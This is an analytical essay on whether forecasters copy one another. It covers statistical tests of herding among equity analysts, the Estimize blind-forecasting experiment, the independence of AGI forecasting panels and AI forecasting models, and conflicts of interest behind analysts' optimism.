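Guedj and Bouchaud also inferred copying, because analysts' earnings forecasts agreed with one another far better than with the outcome. They thought that only copying could explain this. In their data, the error of the consensus was typically three to ten times the dispersion of the forecasts behind it. This ratio, which they called the herding ratio, was about 7 for companies in the eurozone, 10 for American companies in the S&P index, 20 for British and Japanese companies, and 40 for all the American companies in their sample.

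The model of shared and own error shows why that does not follow. If *N* forecasters have no average bias, the ratio of the consensus error to the dispersion is

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{shared}}}{\sigma_{\text{own}}}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{N}}.$$

With eleven analysts, roughly the American average, a ratio of 5 means that the shared error is about five times each analyst's own error. Copying can produce that ratio, but so can relying on the same information. For example, eleven analysts who never see each other's forecasts might all rely on the company's sales guidance. If their forecasts differ by about 2 cents and the guidance turns out to be 10 cents too generous, the ratio is 5.

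Guedj and Bouchaud anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that competent analysts with the same information would make similar forecasts, but argued that the forecasts were so wrong that the information must have been poor, and that poor information should have led analysts to disagree. The last step is weak, because poor information leads to disagreement only when analysts have different pieces of it, and analysts who share the same poor information will make similar wrong forecasts.

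Marinovic and colleagues reject the inference for a related reason. In their model, forecasters share some public information and add independent research of their own. If they are all honest and their research deserves a weight *w*, a large panel has a ratio of √((1 − *w*)/*w*). A weight of 10% gives a ratio of 3, and 1% gives about 10. Guedj and Bouchaud's ratios could therefore mean that analysts hide what they know, or that most of them know little beyond what the company has told everyone.

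Simulations also provide little evidence that analysts copy one another. Gualdi and De Martino (2009), in *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*, simulated 1,000 forecasters who learn from experience whether to use their own information or the average of a group of ten peers. The ratio of error to dispersion rose to about 5 when forecasting ability was spread most unevenly, which they noted was close to the ratios in real markets. However, they divided the squared error by the squared dispersion, so their 5 corresponds to about 2.2 on Guedj and Bouchaud's scale. In any case, showing that copying can produce a high ratio in a simulation does not rule out other causes.

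### A test that allows for shared error

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, found a way to look for herding without measuring dispersion at all. An honest forecast is the middle of what the analyst thinks possible, so earnings should be as likely to land above it as below it. This has to hold whatever else the analyst knew when publishing, and one thing the analyst knew was whether the forecast was above or below the consensus. If *F* is the forecast, *C* the consensus just before it and *A* the actual earnings, honest forecasts satisfy

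$$\Pr(F > A \mid F > C) = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(F < A \mid F < C) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Among forecasts above the consensus, the share that were also above the outcome estimates the first probability. Among forecasts below the consensus, the share that were also below the outcome estimates the second. The test statistic, *S*, is the simple average of the two shares. If analysts are honest, *S* is one half. If they herd, their forecasts fall between the consensus and the outcome too often, and *S* is less than one half. If they exaggerate, *S* is more than one half.

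The analyst with a best estimate of 1.10 has a standard deviation of 0.10. If this analyst herds and publishes 1.05, half a standard deviation below the best estimate, earnings will fall below the forecast only 31% of the time. If the analyst exaggerates and publishes 1.15, half a standard deviation above, earnings will fall below the forecast 69% of the time. For an analyst with a best estimate of 0.90, herding means publishing 0.95 and exaggerating means publishing 0.85, so the percentages are reversed.

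Taking both sides of the consensus is what protects the test from shared error. Suppose that after everyone has published, an unexpected strike reduces earnings by 5 cents. Forecasts above the consensus now overshoot more often and forecasts below it undershoot less often:

| What analysts publish (best estimates 1.10 and 0.90, consensus 1.00) | Shares and *S* with no surprise | Shares and *S* after a 5-cent fall in earnings |
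|---|---|---|
| 1.05 and 0.95 (herding) | 31% and 31%, *S* = 31% | 50% and 16%, *S* = 33% |
| 1.10 and 0.90 (honest) | 50% and 50%, *S* = 50% | 69% and 31%, *S* = 50% |
| 1.15 and 0.85 (anti-herding) | 69% and 69%, *S* = 69% | 84% and 50%, *S* = 67% |

The honest analysts still score one half. They would also score one half if they had all trusted the same bad guidance, or if they were all 5 cents too optimistic, so the errors that spoil the herding ratio cancel out here. If analysts herd or exaggerate, the surprise moves *S* a little toward one half, so the test tends to understate how far they depart from honesty.

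The test can't distinguish an analyst who exaggerates to attract attention from one who sincerely overrates their own research, since both publish 1.15. It also assumes that forecasts don't affect reported earnings, but companies sometimes manage their earnings to meet the consensus, which makes honest forecasts on either side of it look exaggerated. A naive analyst who mostly repeats last year's earnings could look like a herder.

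### What the test found

Bernhardt and colleagues applied the test to American analysts' quarterly earnings forecasts from 1989 to 2001. They found that analysts did not herd but overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information, so forecasts above the consensus were too high and forecasts below it were too low.

Naujoks and colleagues repeated the test on 77,279 forecasts of German companies' annual earnings between 1994 and 2005. For each forecast they rebuilt the consensus that the analyst could have seen the day before, leaving out the analyst's own earlier forecasts and any forecasts more than 90 days old. *S* was 58.3% overall and above 50% in all twelve years. It was lowest in 1998, at 52.3%, when 83% of all forecasts were too high. That year 86% of the forecasts above the consensus overshot and only 18.5% of those below it undershot, so a simple count of errors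 would have reflected little except that earnings fell short of forecasts.

An *S* of 58.3% implies a modest exaggeration. If analysts' uncertainty follows the normal curve, they publish about a fifth of a standard deviation beyond their best estimate, so the analyst in the example would publish 1.12 instead of 1.10. The contest model gives the same result, though the match is partly luck because it depends on assuming that private and public information are equally precise.

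The German analysts exaggerated more when they had more rivals, as one would expect if they were trying to stand out. *S* was 56.4% for companies with up to 20 analysts and 61.0% for companies with more than 45. But the relationship was reversed in the American data, so the finding isn't settled. Naujoks and colleagues also found no link between experience and herding, unlike the earlier research on careers and bold forecasts. Their measure of experience is poor, since an analyst who moved to another broker counted as a new person, but the earlier researchers relied on distance from the consensus, which can't distinguish caution from ignorance.

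Chen and Jiang independently devised much the same test and ran it on 1.37 million American quarterly forecasts from 1985 to 2001. Forecasts above the consensus were too high 67.4% of the time, while forecasts below it were too low only 41.2% of the time. The average, 54.3%, again points to exaggeration. But analysts went much too far when they had good news about a company and, by Chen and Jiang's reading, not far enough when they had bad news.

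Chen and Jiang also tested whether analysts exaggerate on purpose. They measured ability by how often an analyst's forecast would have moved the consensus toward the actual result, which doesn't depend on whether the analyst exaggerates. Among analysts with similar past records, the less able ones exaggerated more. If overconfidence were the cause, analysts would base their confidence on their records, so ability should have made no further difference. Analysts also exaggerated more about heavily traded shares, where striking news earns their employers more in commissions. They concluded that incentives mattered more than self-deception, though their evidence doesn't rule out overconfidence in particular analysts.

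### The case for herding

The best evidence for herding comes mainly from buy and sell recommendations. Ivo Welch found in 2000 that an analyst's change of recommendation influenced the next two analysts' changes, as did the existing consensus. Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Woojin Kim found that share prices reacted more strongly to recommendations further from the consensus. This suggests herding, because if analysts are reluctant to leave the consensus, one who does so must have strong reasons, and investors should take more notice.

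This result has another possible explanation. Even if every analyst is honest, a recommendation that agrees with the others may repeat news that is already in the share price, while one that disagrees may contain something new. Herding could also be more likely in recommendations than in earnings forecasts, because an analyst who disagrees with the others can't later point to a published figure that shows "buy" was right.

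Kim and Shim's *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* finds strong evidence of an incentive to herd in earnings forecasts themselves. In its model, as more analysts join, forecasts bunch together if each analyst gains from being near the others and spread out if each gains from being different. Kim and Shim tested which happens using mergers between brokerages, which change the number of analysts covering a company for reasons that usually have nothing to do with its earnings. The conclusion depends on the model describing analysts fairly, and a merger may remove a particular type of analyst rather than one chosen at random. Still, the design is better than comparing companies that attract many analysts with companies that attract few.

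An incentive to herd doesn't always lead to forecasts that herd. Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, describe analysts who dislike being wrong and also dislike standing out. An analyst of this sort chooses the forecast *f* that makes

$$(f - A)^2 + \rho\,(f - C)^2$$

as small as possible on average, where ρ measures the dislike of standing out. The answer is the analyst's own estimate plus ρ times the consensus, all divided by 1 + ρ. With ρ at 0.5, an estimate of 1.10 and a consensus of 1.00, the analyst publishes about 1.07. Now suppose that wishful thinking has led the analyst to give the private research 90% of the weight instead of the 50% it deserves. The analyst sincerely expects 1.18 and publishes 1.12. The test of Bernhardt and colleagues would class this as anti-herding, correctly, although the analyst was trying to fit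 in. Both results could therefore hold for the same analysts.

Banerjee and colleagues tested their idea on forecasts from 2007 to 2025, using analysts who forecast a company's earnings and its capital spending on the same day. They compared how much each analyst revised a forecast between two years ahead and one year ahead with the error that remained. The analysts revised their earnings forecasts too little and their capital spending forecasts for the same companies too much. They suggest that clients and employers check earnings forecasts closely and soon, which limits wishful thinking, while capital spending figures come out later and matter less to an analyst's career. Overreaction was stronger at longer horizons and among analysts who had followed a company for longer.

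Banerjee and colleagues infer the cost of wishful thinking from the type of forecast, since it can't be observed directly. They also measure reactions to news rather than distance from the consensus, so their finding about earnings doesn't overturn the results above, though it is in some tension with them. If they are right about the cause, forecasts that nobody will check for many years should suffer more from overconfidence than from timidity.

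### The same data, different answers

How much herding a study finds sometimes depends on the test. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a European Central Bank working paper, Allayioti and Garratt ran several tests on professional forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar, using data from as early as 1994 to 2024. One test checked whether forecasters who had been above the consensus later revised downward, and vice versa. It indicated herding in 86% of the combinations of forecaster, currency and horizon. With an older consensus, which forecasters were more certain to have seen, the share fell to 44%.

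Allayioti and Garratt then tested whether a forecaster's distance from the consensus predicted the forecaster's eventual error. They found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51% of cases, anti-herding in 31% and herding in 18%. The results of a similar test by Bernhardt and colleagues also leaned toward anti-herding. The revision test most likely gave a different result because it can't distinguish herding from the correction of mistakes. A forecaster who was far from the consensus by accident will probably move back toward it the next month, even without looking at anyone else's forecast. Allayioti and Garratt think that differences of opinion, noise and overreaction explain their data better than genuine herding does.

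Economists who forecast output and housing also seem to exaggerate their differences from one another. Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann found anti-herding in forecasts of how many new homes builders would start. Marinovic and colleagues estimated that forecasters of American economic growth in *Business Week*'s surveys gave their own research a weight of 27% when they should have given it 13%. That estimate is based on 1,318 forecasts covering only 33 years, and it assumes that the forecasters' private errors were independent. It implies that the forecasts in a typical year should have had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, but the actual figure was 0.84, so some of the error that the study treated as private was probably shared.

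Anonymous surveys should provide a cleaner test, because forecasters whose names are never published have no public reputation to protect. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters doesn't publish names, and Marinovic and colleagues found that its forecasts were even more spread out than those in *Business Week*'s survey, which does. They suspected that the anonymous forecasters exaggerated more, but the named ones may equally have been herding. Forecasters also often appear to send the same figures to both surveys, in which case the comparison shows very little.

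### What survives the disagreement

A narrow spread of forecasts is not evidence of copying, whichever side is right about herding. Whether analysts copy one another depends on what they are forecasting and how soon someone checks it. In samples from two countries, earnings forecasts examined with the test of Bernhardt and colleagues, or a very similar one, mildly exaggerate analysts' differences from the consensus. Recommendations, which have no clear outcome to check, look more like herding. Neither result gives a reliable correction for another group of forecasters, because the direction of the effect changes with the task and sometimes with the test.

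Mild exaggeration may not need correcting when the aim is a good average. Suppose eleven analysts each do independent research that is as reliable as the public information. Their research averages 1.20, while the public information points to 1.00. Honest analysts each publish a figure halfway between their own research and 1.00, so their forecasts average 1.10. Someone who could see all eleven pieces of research would give the public information only one-twelfth of the weight and forecast 1.18. The honest average is lower because it counts the public information eleven times, once in each forecast. If the analysts exaggerate as they would in the contest, their forecasts average 1.12, which is slightly closer to 1.18. Herding moves the average further from 1.18, because the forecasts then reflect less of the research.

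None of these tests measures how much analysts' best estimates depend on seeing each other's forecasts. An analyst who gives the consensus the weight it deserves passes the test of Bernhardt and colleagues, but that analyst's errors are no longer independent of everyone else's. To find out how much this matters, researchers have to hide the consensus from some forecasters and show it to others, as the experiment on Estimize did.

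## Are AI forecasters independent of each other?

The best experiment on hiding the consensus took place on Estimize in 2015 and grew out of a study of which pages the site's users viewed. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) used a record of every page that users opened between March 2012 and March 2015. It focused on the release page, which shows a company's past earnings, Wall Street's consensus, the current Estimize consensus and each user's forecast. If a user had this page open for more than five seconds before forecasting, Da and Huang assumed that the user had seen the other forecasts. This applied to about 36% of forecasts for the average company's quarterly results.

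For the same company and quarter, users who had looked at other users' forecasts came about 0.7 cents a share closer to actual earnings than users who hadn't. But when Da and Huang averaged each group's forecasts for 2,127 earnings reports, the users who hadn't looked had the more accurate average 59% of the time.

### Better forecasters, worse average

Both findings can hold because of an identity that applies to any set of *N* forecasts. If *f<sub>i</sub>* is one person's forecast, *f̄* the average forecast and *A* the outcome, then

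$$(\bar f - A)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i - A)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2.$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Seeing other people's forecasts usually reduces both the individual errors and the variance. The average forecast gets worse if the variance falls by more than the average squared error does.

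Suppose AGI arrives in 2040, and three people forecast it in turn. Their private views are 2050, 2034 and 2042. If they forecast without seeing each other's dates, their average is 2042, which is two years too late. If instead the second and third each publish a date halfway between their own view and the average of the forecasts so far, the three published dates are 2050, 2042 and 2044. The individual forecasts are now more accurate on average, with mean squared error falling from 47 to 40. But their average is a little after 2045, more than five years too late, because the first person's 2050 influenced the other two forecasts.

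Forecasters can learn from each other without distorting the average. If all three had made their forecasts without seeing the others' and then moved halfway toward their average of 2042, the average would have stayed at 2042. The distortion comes from counting the early forecasts more than once.

Da and Huang also estimated how much weight users gave their own research. Users who hadn't looked at the release page gave it about 1.7 times the weight it deserved, and those who had looked gave it about 1.2 times. Looking at the page therefore led people to weight their own research more accurately, but it also kept some of what they knew out of the average.

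### The experiment

People who know little about a company have the most reason to look at other forecasts, so the users who looked may have differed from the rest in other ways. To rule this out, Da and Huang persuaded Estimize to run an experiment in the second and third quarters of 2015. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid the Estimize forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had made their own. These users could still see Wall Street's consensus. Da and Huang then paired each blind forecast with the nearest one in time from a user who could see everything, and kept the 103 sets of results with at least 15 such pairs.

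Individual blind forecasts were less accurate by about a quarter of a cent, but they were more varied, and their average was more accurate than that of the other forecasts in 62 of the 103 cases. Da and Huang report that the chance of such a result would be less than one in 10,000 if the two methods were equally good. That is hard to reconcile with the count, because 103 tosses of a fair coin produce at least 62 heads about once in forty tries. The experiment is decent but not overwhelming evidence for blind forecasting.

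In a pilot covering 13 companies, the blind users could see the release page as soon as they had forecast, and could then revise. The average of their first answers was more accurate than the average of their revised answers for ten companies, less accurate for two, and tied for one. The differences were mostly tiny. For Apple, the average of 133 forecasters missed by 7.44 cents a share before they looked and by 7.45 cents after. By the paper's figures, blindness reduced the errors on the ten companies by a total of 3.2 cents and increased the errors on the other two by the same total, nearly all of it on Gilead. The average for Goldman Sachs missed by $1.67 before and $1.68 after, so hiding the forecasts did almost nothing to reduce that much larger error.

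Estimize switched the whole site to blind forecasting in November 2015. Its consensus had beaten Wall Street's 56.7% of the time before the experiment, and it did so 64.1% of the time in the year after the switch, for the same companies and quarters of the year. The site may have changed in other ways, so the switch may not explain all of the improvement. The gain was largest for companies with ten or fewer forecasts, where the winning rate rose from 55% to 64%. For companies with more than 30 forecasts, it rose from 62% to 67%, which could be due to chance. Panels of several hundred AI experts might therefore gain less from blind forecasting than a dozen analysts would.

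### When seeing other answers does no harm

Other experiments suggest that a crowd's accuracy depends on which of the others' answers people see. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) put 1,000 questions to nearly 2,000 people online, on subjects from national populations to the emotion in a photographed face. Some people answered alone. Others saw the crowd's answer so far, or the three latest answers, or three answers from the people who said they were most confident. The crowd did worse when people saw its running answer. In the other two groups it did about as well as when everyone answered alone.

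Simoiu and colleagues also review experiments in which contact between people improved the crowd's accuracy. In one, people guessed the number of sweets in a jar. Showing them the average guess pushed the crowd's estimate too high, while showing them the best guess so far prevented extreme guesses and brought the crowd close to the truth. Nobody can show AGI forecasters the best guess so far. Asher Koriat found that discussion made groups more accurate on questions where most individuals were already right, and less accurate where most were wrong. A panel that doesn't know whether its majority is right therefore can't tell whether debate will help. Very little of this evidence is about the future, which was the subject of only five of Simoiu and colleagues' 50 topics.

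### How much copying each AI source allows

ESPAI respondents answer privately, usually once, and cannot see each other's answers. Their answers also vary widely, which suggests that they don't copy each other much. For full automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Respondents may have read the headline date from an earlier round, but so may anyone else who follows the subject.

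LEAP panelists also answer privately, but they do so every month, and the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the results in between. When a question is repeated, a panelist could remember or look up the previous median. This is a much weaker influence than seeing a figure on the screen while answering, and a new question has no earlier figure to copy.

Metaculus is the closest to Estimize before the switch, since it normally shows users the community prediction before they forecast. The site hides the prediction for a while on new questions, so it can't influence the earliest forecasts. After that, a lazy user can copy it and expect a good accuracy score, because it is usually accurate. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* reports one forecaster's suspicion that most of the 25 to 45 people on each of a set of animal-welfare questions did little more than skim and slightly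 adjust the existing prediction.

Forecasts don't seem to bunch together as a question attracts more people, which we would expect if many latecomers copied earlier forecasts. On Metaculus's settled yes-or-no questions, the middle half of forecasts spans about 21 percentage points both when eight people have forecast and when 32 have. This is evidence against copying that increases with the number of forecasters, but a constant amount of copying from the start would produce the same pattern, and most of the questions were not about AI.

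Company leaders forecast in public, where other leaders and everyone on the panels can see them. Da and Huang found that prominence alone can sway a crowd's forecasts. They ranked Estimize users by how often other users looked them up, giving more weight to lookups by prominent users. The prominent users were no more accurate than the rest, but when they forecast above the consensus, the final consensus rose. When they did so while the share price of the company they were forecasting was falling, the final consensus was less accurate.

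Nobody seems to have run a similar analysis on AI forecasters. The median LEAP expert expects slower progress than the heads of the AI companies do, so the panel hasn't simply adopted their dates, although their statements may still have moved its forecasts closer to theirs. The evidence of deference among AI forecasters consists of one forecaster's impression and a few indirect measures, which neither establish copying nor rule it out.

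### Questions that the panel will settle itself

The LEAP panel's own vote will decide whether AGI exists, and whether AI progress up to the end of 2030 counts as slow, moderate or rapid. Panelists have a good reason to care what the others think on these questions, because the most accurate answer is the best prediction of other people's opinions.

A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, objected to this in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, after Yarrow Bouchard had noticed the problem. The experts' average answer of 23% was a forecast of the share of panelists who will vote "rapid", but the institute's report had presented it as the chance of rapid progress. Such an answer mixes a view about AI with a view about the panel. Take someone who expects 90% of panelists to vote "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to do so if it isn't. If this person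 gives rapid progress a probability of *p*, the share to forecast is

$$0.9\,p + 0.2\,(1-p).$$

If *p* is 23%, the answer is 36%. For the answer to be 23%, *p* would have to be only about 4%. Someone who trusted the panel to vote unanimously and correctly would also answer 23%, but would mean a 23% chance.

The arithmetic also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP uses squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible vote shares. Under absolute error, the best answer for anyone who thought rapid progress unlikely would be 20%, whatever exact probability they gave it. titotal doubted that many panelists worked any of this out. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

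The institute corrected the wording but defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question about progress could never be scored. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, said that some people will call progress rapid whatever happens, and that it is useful to have even them forecast what their colleagues will say. He also thought the error had little effect on the report's main findings.

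titotal accepted the case for scoring and agreed that the rest of the report stood. But one number can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel. titotal suggested asking for both, starting with the plain probability of rapid progress and following it with the probability that the panel will choose "rapid", which can be scored. A comparison of the two answers would also show how far panelists think they differ from their colleagues.

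Using the panel's own vote to settle forecasts raises a further problem for independence. When Estimize users moved toward the consensus, their forecasts lost some of their own information, but those forecasts were still judged against actual earnings. When the panel decides, the consensus is part of the answer, and results from earlier waves are evidence of how the panel will vote, so copying them can be good forecasting. The panelists of 2030 will have seen what AI can do by then, so their vote will probably be informative if progress has been spectacular or very disappointing. If progress falls in between, the vote may reflect little more than how the panel's opinions have drifted.

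Bouchard also complained that the slowest of the three scenarios was already ambitious. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Panelists who expected even slower progress had no scenario that matched their view. Every panelist read the same three scenarios, so if the scenarios pushed people toward predicting faster progress, answering in private would not have prevented that shared bias.

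### Reading the same charts

Forecasters can also make the same mistake because they have read the same things. Anyone who forecasts AI is likely to know the main benchmark charts, the surveys described above, and scenarios such as *AI 2027*. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* describes Metaculus questions on deep learning, each with 25 to 35 forecasters and few comments, where most of the skill seemed to be in extending a trend and putting a sensible range around it. If thirty people extend the same trend, their answers amount to roughly one independent forecast, even if none of them sees the others' answers.

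Only 32 of 408 comparisons between LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed a statistically significant difference in their forecasts of AI progress. That is 8%, not much above the 5% that chance would produce. People with such different training might agree because they use the same public evidence, or because the evidence really does point one way. Forecasts varied widely within each group, so the experts are not all repeating the same forecast. Counting how many of the panelists' written explanations rest on the same few sources could help show why the groups agree.

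### Asking the same machines

Many forecasters may soon rely on AI systems, which would be harder to notice than reliance on a chart. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark, which mixes questions generated from economic and other data with questions from prediction markets and platforms. The leading system, from the start-up Cassi AI, uses several models to search for news and write sub-questions, then another model to produce the final forecast.

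Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, replied in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing improving machines with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. The institute had already listed this as a caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters. Metaculus has a more current comparison because its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points.

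Copying can be mistaken for skill on ForecastBench's market questions, because entrants receive the current market price along with each question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it. An entrant that repeated the price would therefore have outscored most of the field without adding any information to the market's forecast.

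De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and add to their own analysis. It makes sense to do this, and to give the systems more weight as they improve. But as on Estimize, while each forecaster benefits from consulting a good AI system, their forecasts also become more alike, so averaging them helps less. Hiding the panel's median won't prevent this, because forecasters can still consult the same chatbot on their own.

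Using several chatbots may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 settled Metaculus questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If *N* equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is worth

$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, and any number of such models are worth no more than 1.3.

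Part of that correlation is unavoidable. Two people who each say 50% for a hundred coin tosses have perfectly correlated errors even if they have never met, because both have the same error on every toss. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research, but that research may have used tasks with less luck in them, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people. The models were also much weaker than today's.

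Newer models still tend to agree with each other. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, asked five models 113 questions and searched for the best team of five forecasts, allowing up to three from the same model. The best team used four models. Removing Grok 4 worsened the team's score by 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was third best on its own. Replacing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro worsened it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was valuable because its forecasts were less like the others'. The sample is small and the results have no confidence intervals, so the order of the models is more reliable than the sizes of the differences.

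Spiro also looked for signs that AI had changed what people forecast. For 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Spiro compared the last community prediction recorded before that month with the first one recorded after February 1, 2023. Forecasts had moved toward those that language models would later give, but after adjusting for the general movement toward the truth, the remaining shift was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a shift of the size it estimated. It also covers a period when chatbots forecast much worse than the Metaculus crowd, so forecasters had little reason to follow them. It can't show whether AI influences forecasters now that the best systems are about as good as the best people.

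### A test for AI panels

A panel such as LEAP could measure most of this directly by applying the design of the Estimize pilot to AI forecasts. Panelists would first answer alone and list the main sources they used, including any AI system. The institute would then show them the panel's median and a selection of the reasons given, and ask for a second answer. It would record both answers and, once the questions were settled, score them and check whether the average of the first answers or of the second was closer to the truth.

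The second answers would also suit the test of Bernhardt and colleagues, because the consensus that each panelist had seen would be on record. The test measures how often forecasts above the consensus turn out too high and how often forecasts below it turn out too low. It works best on quantities, for which LEAP already asks for a median, and it needs outcomes that fall within the range of the forecasts. If a surprise puts the result above every forecast, for example, all the forecasts below the consensus are too low and none of those above it are too high. The two rates then average one half, the score of honest forecasters, however the panelists chose their forecasts.

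The main obstacle is that too few questions have settled. Da and Huang needed 103 sets of results to get a finding that chance alone would produce about one time in forty. LEAP's first ten waves had five or six questions each, and many of those won't settle until 2030 or later. The institute would need to ask more questions that settle within a year and exclude the panel's later votes from the test.

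The institute could also vary what panelists read. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on AI forecasters, describes an experiment in which AI agents given different evidence avoided the herding that occurred when they all had the same evidence. A panel could similarly give each group of experts a different set of charts before the first answer. If the groups' averages then differed by several years, the forecast would depend heavily on the choice of charts.

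## Why equity analysts have been too optimistic

Analysts' earnings forecasts have been too high on average, so averaging them cannot remove the error, whether or not analysts copy one another. Guedj and Bouchaud estimate that between 1987 and 2004 the average relative bias was about 60% a year before the earnings announcement and about 10% a month before it. Analysts were more optimistic about small companies than large ones. Guedj and Bouchaud suspect this is because more people care about a large company's results, so its analysts are under more pressure to be right.

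The bias was large in the early 1990s, nearly disappeared between 1993 and 1995, and grew again during the internet bubble. By 2003 it was small for forecasts made three months ahead, though still significant at six months.

A forecast that repeated last year's earnings was significantly less biased than analysts' forecasts made eleven months ahead, and about as accurate. So a lack of information can't explain the optimism, since anyone could look up last year's figure.

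Subtracting the bias would barely improve a forecast for a single company, because even just before the earnings announcement the typical error was between 100% and 200% of the forecast earnings. If the typical error is 150% and the bias is 10%, removing the bias completely reduces the error only to 149.7%. The correction matters when adding up forecasts for hundreds of companies, because much of the other error then cancels but the bias doesn't.

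### Investment-banking business

The best-known explanation is that analysts' employers earn fees from the companies that analysts write about. An investment bank, the lead underwriter, manages a company's first sale of shares to the public, or initial public offering (IPO), and the company expects the bank's analyst to write about it afterwards. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) reports that analysts who helped to win such deals could earn bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who didn't. It also cites a Morgan Stanley memo, which the *Wall Street Journal* published in 1992, stating the policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

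Michaely and Womack studied 391 American IPOs from 1990 and 1991 and the 214 "buy" recommendations that analysts issued on them within a year, 112 by the lead underwriter's analyst and 102 by analysts elsewhere. They compared each share's return with that of companies of similar size. Shares had typically fallen slightly in the month before an underwriter's analyst recommended them, and had typically risen in the month before other analysts did. In the year afterwards, shares that underwriters' analysts recommended did 5.3 percentage points worse than similar companies, and those that other analysts recommended did 13.1 points better.

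To test whether the banks that managed most IPOs had worse analysts, Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of its own IPOs with its recommendations of other banks' IPOs. At 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, the other banks' IPOs did better. The same analysts seem to have judged well when their employer had no stake in the company.

That still doesn't prove that they wrote things they didn't believe. A bank's analysts may sincerely overrate a company after months of getting to know it, or the company may have picked the bank whose analyst already liked it most. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals to choose between deliberate bias and this kind of selection as the explanation, and 23 chose deliberate bias. The other three were all investment bankers. A poll this small is evidence of little more than what people in the business suspected.

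Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, made a closer comparison using listed companies that sold more shares between 1989 and 1994. They paired a forecast or recommendation by the lead underwriter's analyst with one made within 60 days of it by an analyst whose bank had no underwriting tie to the company.

| Issued before the share sale | Lead underwriter's analyst | Analyst with no tie |
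|---|---|---|
| Earnings forecast for the current year, as % of share price (775 pairs) | 7.04 | 7.09 |
| Earnings forecast for the next year, as % of share price (745 pairs) | 9.88 | 9.80 |
| Average recommendation, from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell) (436 pairs) | 1.74 | 2.10 |
| Share of recommendations that were "buy" or "strong buy" | 79.8% | 61.3% |
| Share that were "sell" or "strong sell" | 0.7% | 5.8% |

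Recommendations differed a great deal, but earnings forecasts hardly differed at all. Lin and McNichols point out that the gap was widest where readers would find it hardest to prove an analyst wrong. Readers can check an earnings forecast against the earnings a company reports each year, but a recommendation often has no stated period or target return, so nobody can say exactly when it was wrong.

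Investment-banking ties themselves can't be the source of the general optimism in near-term earnings forecasts, because analysts with no tie made forecasts just as high as the underwriters' analysts did. The hope of winning a company's next deal is also a fairly weak explanation for the optimism of analysts at other banks, since the lead underwriter kept the lead role in 65% of a company's later share sales.

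Lin and McNichols also examined whether analysts slanted their views or companies chose banks whose analysts favored them. Lead underwriters' analysts were already more favorable three years before the share sale, which fits selection, although a bank that wanted the business might start flattering early. Investors' reactions suggest slanting. If companies had simply chosen the bank whose analyst liked them best, investors should have discounted all of that analyst's recommendations. They took the "buys" at face value, but share prices fell further after a "hold" from the lead underwriter's analyst than after one from any other analyst, apparently because investors read it as "sell".

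Michaely and Womack found a large difference in later returns between the two groups' recommendations, but Lin and McNichols found none. Lin and McNichols counted returns only until the analyst changed the recommendation or stopped covering the company, which is fairer to an analyst who corrects a mistake. The companies they studied were also already public when the analysts wrote, so investors had more information to check the recommendations against.

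### Promotion

Analysts might also be optimistic because it helps their careers, regardless of their employer's deals. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. The study had no data on pay, so it ranked the brokerages by prestige and recorded which analysts moved to a more or less prestigious one.

Accuracy helped analysts' careers. The least accurate analysts were about 62% more likely than others to move down, and the most accurate were about 52% more likely to move up. Among equally accurate analysts, those who most often forecast above the consensus were 38% less likely to move down and 90% more likely to move up. These percentages are relative, so if one analyst in fifty normally moved up in a year, a 90% increase would make it about one in twenty-six. Accuracy mattered less and optimism more for analysts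 covering companies that their own employer had underwritten. Accuracy also mattered less in 1996–2000 than in the decade before, and there is slightly weaker evidence that optimism mattered more.

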